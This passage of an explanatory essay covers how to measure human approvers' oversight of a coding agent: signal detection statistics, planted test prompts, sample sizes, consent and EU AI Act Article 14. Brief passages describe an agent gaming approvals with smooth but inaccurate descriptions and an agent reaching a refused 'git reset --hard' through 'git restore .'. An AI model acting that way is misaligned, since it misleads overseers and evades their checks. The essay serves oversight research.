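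In the earlier hard reset example, a needless refusal loses 10 minutes and a harmful approval loses 60. With those losses and the organised display's d′ of 1.77, the best c is 0.23 if 10% of requests are unsafe, close to the volunteers' actual 0.19. If only 1% are unsafe, the best c is 1.58, and an approver who used it would refuse 24% of unsafe requests and fewer than 1% of legitimate ones. This minimises the time lost, even though a 24% catch rate looks negligent.

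The result reverses if the harm is large. Suppose unsafe requests still make up 1% but each harmful approval destroys 40 hours of work. The best approver would then refuse 92% of unsafe requests and 35% of legitimate ones. A team can't judge a catch rate without knowing how much harm the unsafe requests could do, so it should report d′ and c for each level of severity.

A low d′ doesn't show who or what caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring AI as a signal detection task that gets harder when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. An attentive person who sees only `git reset --hard` and knows nothing else about the folder has a d′ of zero.

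If the testers in Anthropic's study refused 3% of harmless prompts, as assumed earlier, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 or more prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had higher sensitivity even with the short description, but half the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and reviewing was their only task.

### A study a team could run

Suppose a company has about 50 developers who approve a coding agent's actions by hand, and it wants to know which gap causes most of the risk.

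A study of approvers' context would start by recording what they saw. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. It also recommends storing the full context of the decision before notifying the reviewer. That order matters for a study because a record assembled afterwards can include facts that nobody had at the time.

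The study also needs to log an exact copy of the display, which details the approver opened, when the harness collected each fact, and the state of the affected files before and after the action. The log will contain private code and messages, so the company should limit who can read it and how long it keeps it.

Most prompts are routine, so a simple random sample would contain few of the dangerous ones. The researchers should therefore sample by severity and then weight the results to correct for it. For example, 10,000 prompts might include 9,000 of low severity, 900 of medium severity and 100 of high severity. If the researchers examine 100 of each and find wrong decisions in 2%, 5% and 20%, a plain average would put the error rate at 9%. Weighting each group by its share of all prompts gives 2.45%. The researchers should also report the 20% error rate for high-severity prompts separately.

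On a random tenth of the sampled prompts, the harness would ask questions before accepting an answer. For a hard reset, three would be enough:

- Which files will this change?
- Could you get the old contents back afterwards?
- How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this will remove work somebody wants?

The answers to the first two questions show whether the approver can predict the effects, and the third provides the probability for a Brier score. The prompt stays visible during the questions, whereas a SAGAT test blanks the screen, because the aim is to learn what approvers can get from the prompt. Timing the answers, as in SPAM, would show whether approvers already knew the facts or had to look for them.

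The questions will change some decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar questions, such as what assumption an approval rests on, because they make people think. Since the harness randomly picks which prompts include questions, the researchers can measure the effect by comparing refusal rates with and without them. If developers refuse 6% of resets after answering questions and 3% without them, the questions changed about three decisions in a hundred. The company might then keep the questions for severe actions.

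### Planted prompts and comparison readers

Dangerous requests are too rare in ordinary work to give a reliable unsafe approval rate, so the study would add planted prompts. As in Anthropic's study, these prompts should change only the text on the screen. In a developer's own project, the harness should reveal the test immediately after the click, because someone who approved a fake reset may otherwise start looking for lost work. The harness should also keep the test out of the agent's conversation, so that the agent doesn't respond to a refusal of something it never requested.

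A planted prompt can test whether approvers take in what they are shown only if the screen contains a reason to refuse. For example, `git reset --hard` alone isn't a fair test, but it becomes one if the screen also lists the developer's own modified files, which the command would discard.

The tests should include acceptable requests that look unusual, such as a hard reset with a status line showing that the folder is clean. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a test which counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. An approver who refuses every reset would catch all the bad ones planted in the test but would also refuse the acceptable one.

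To separate the display gap from the uptake gap, the researchers would give a sample of real and planted requests to two other readers. One sees the same display as the approver, with no time limit. The other sees the full record, including the earlier steps, the state of the files and the results of any trial run. Each reader decides whether to approve each request, and the researchers calculate the average decision loss for the approver and for each reader, using penalties they set beforehand.

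| Who decides | Average loss per prompt | Difference from the next line |
|---|---|---|
| The approver, during work | 5.0 minutes | 1.0 minute: uptake |
| A reader with the same display and unlimited time | 4.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes: display |
| A reader with the full record | 0.5 minutes | None |

In this example, the company should improve the prompt before it trains its developers, because even a careful reader of the prompt loses four minutes. The remaining half-minute could come from changes after the full record was complete, effects that only appeared when the action ran, or the reader's mistakes.

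The comparison can go wrong if the approver knows things the readers don't. A developer who committed everything a minute ago may do better than the reader with the same display, which makes the uptake gap negative. Asking approvers what they already knew about the folder and telling both readers would reduce the problem. The researchers should also give some requests to two full-record readers. If those two often disagree about what the approver should have done, the right answer is partly a matter of opinion.

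A company might use a language model as the reader because it is cheap and doesn't get tired, but models have response biases too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review another assistant's recommendations. The evidence needed to catch every error was always visible, and the models caught almost all of them. But when a recommendation came with a longer account of how the assistant had checked its work, some models rejected correct recommendations more often. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model, while the two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced the problem. A company that uses a model as the reader therefore needs to measure that model's false-alarm rate. Otherwise, false alarms caused by long records could be mistaken for a display gap.

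Zhu and Cai argue that tests of oversight should also cover how well people intervene and whether the system recovers. Researchers should check what happened after each refusal. An agent refused permission to run `git reset --hard` could ask to run `git restore .` instead, which can discard many of the same edits. A developer who refuses the first command and approves the second may lose those edits despite having recognized the danger.

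### How many planted prompts are enough?

The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. To estimate a catch rate of that size to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.136 × (1 − 0.136) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 181

So about 180 planted prompts are enough if every answer is independent. The number depends on the catch rate, which the company doesn't know in advance. If its developers catch half the dangerous prompts, the company needs about 385 for the same precision.

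Answers from the same person aren't independent, because careful people tend to be careful every time. If each person answers m planted prompts and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the study needs more prompts by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each developer sees ten planted prompts and the correlation is 0.2, an illustrative value, the factor is 2.8. The study then needs about 507 planted prompts, which requires 51 developers. If each developer gets 40 prompts a day and one in a hundred is planted, the study takes about five weeks. It also needs acceptable test requests, which are not counted in the 507.

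Showing each person more planted prompts can't make up for having too few people. With 20 developers and the same correlation, the study can never provide more information than 100 independent answers would, so the margin of error stays above 6 percentage points. This limit applies if the company wants to draw conclusions about developers in general. If it cares only about those 20 people, each extra prompt makes the estimate more precise.

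Planting more prompts finishes the study sooner but makes the result less realistic. If one real request in a thousand is dangerous and the study plants one in a hundred, dangerous-looking requests become 11 times as common. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the study will probably overstate the share of real dangers they catch. Extra prompts also use up reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people more often can be less safe, because every request pushes a tired reviewer toward approving by habit.

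### Why click times and approval rates are weak evidence

Approval times and the number of requests people approve don't reliably show how much context an approver has, though companies will be tempted to rely on them because harnesses can record them easily. A long delay may mean that the person was reading carefully or was away, and a short one may reflect habit or expertise. In the four-display experiment, people took longer with the full log than with the organised display, yet approved more unsafe requests. Very short times are more informative, because somebody who approves a list of forty files in half a second hasn't read it.

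Approval rates have the weaknesses already seen in Anthropic's 97% figure. They also don't count interruptions, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses to conclude that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

Patterns over time may be more useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching whether review gets faster while approval rates stay the same, whether people spend more time on more complex actions, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because a developer who has learned where to look also gets faster and opens fewer details. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose rejecting a bank's claim that people approve an agent's actions if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. But they say it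 is still an open question which log patterns show careful review, and whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

A company could help answer both questions by comparing its logs with the results of its planted prompts. If developers who open the file list catch far more planted resets than those who don't, opening the list is a reasonable sign of care for that kind of action. This would no longer hold once developers learned that the company was counting how often they opened the list.

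### Consent and gaming

Testing approvers secretly at work is a form of surveillance, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Hsu and colleagues likewise call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. Developers should agree beforehand to receive test prompts at unannounced times, know what the company records, and be able to leave the study without penalty. The researchers have to link each person's answers to allow for repeated measures, but they can use codes instead of names and give managers only group results.

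People who know about the tests will probably be more careful than usual. This bias is worth accepting, and it makes a poor result more convincing. If developers who expect test prompts still approve most of the dangerous ones, those who don't expect them are unlikely to do better.

The company also has to decide what happens when an approver misses a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests offering a break or a change of task. This gives people little reason to cheat, whereas a penalty gives them a strong reason, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to refuse anything unusual. Similarly, a target for reading time would lead people to leave prompts open while they do something else, and a harness supplier with a target for coverage could print the whole log on every prompt.

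Pairing measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another. Evaluators should always report unsafe approvals alongside legitimate ones, and coverage alongside the accuracy of people's predictions. Armesto and Kolb similarly want evaluators to look at unauthorised actions that never reached a person together with needless escalations, since a system can reduce either by increasing the other.

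Agents could also learn to game the measures. If a developer trains an agent on which requests people approve, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident, simple descriptions even when they are inaccurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as a feedback loop in which worse oversight produces agents that are harder to oversee. Developers would remove much of that incentive by scoring the agent on the effects of its actions and keeping approvals out of its reward.

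### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment or credit scoring and those built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

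It doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act) and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws (Annex I). Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

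*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no test or pass mark for any of the five, but most correspond fairly closely to one of the measures above.

| What overseers must be able to do | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Effect predictions, and d′ on planted prompts |
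| Remain aware of automation bias | Unsafe approvals with and without the agent's own description on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | Effect predictions and the Brier score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Share of refusals that prevent the harm, and share of actions that people can undo within a set time |
| Stop the system safely | Time from pressing stop to the last effect, and the state the system is left in |

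The legal requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias doesn't define a way to measure it. A provider could try to meet the requirement with a training video that teaches every overseer what the term means. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions alone don't remove the bias, so the overseers might still approve whatever the agent recommends. Comparing their decisions with and without the recommendation would show whether awareness makes any difference.

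Article 14 also doesn't mention approval prompts, how old the information on a screen is, or whether an action's effects match what the person approved. A system could fall short despite asking for approval before every action, if the prompts leave out what overseers need, or comply without ever asking, if people can monitor and stop it effectively. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and leaves the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured.

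For some biometric identification systems, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control where the law considers this disproportionate. The number of reviewers is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. If each caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%.
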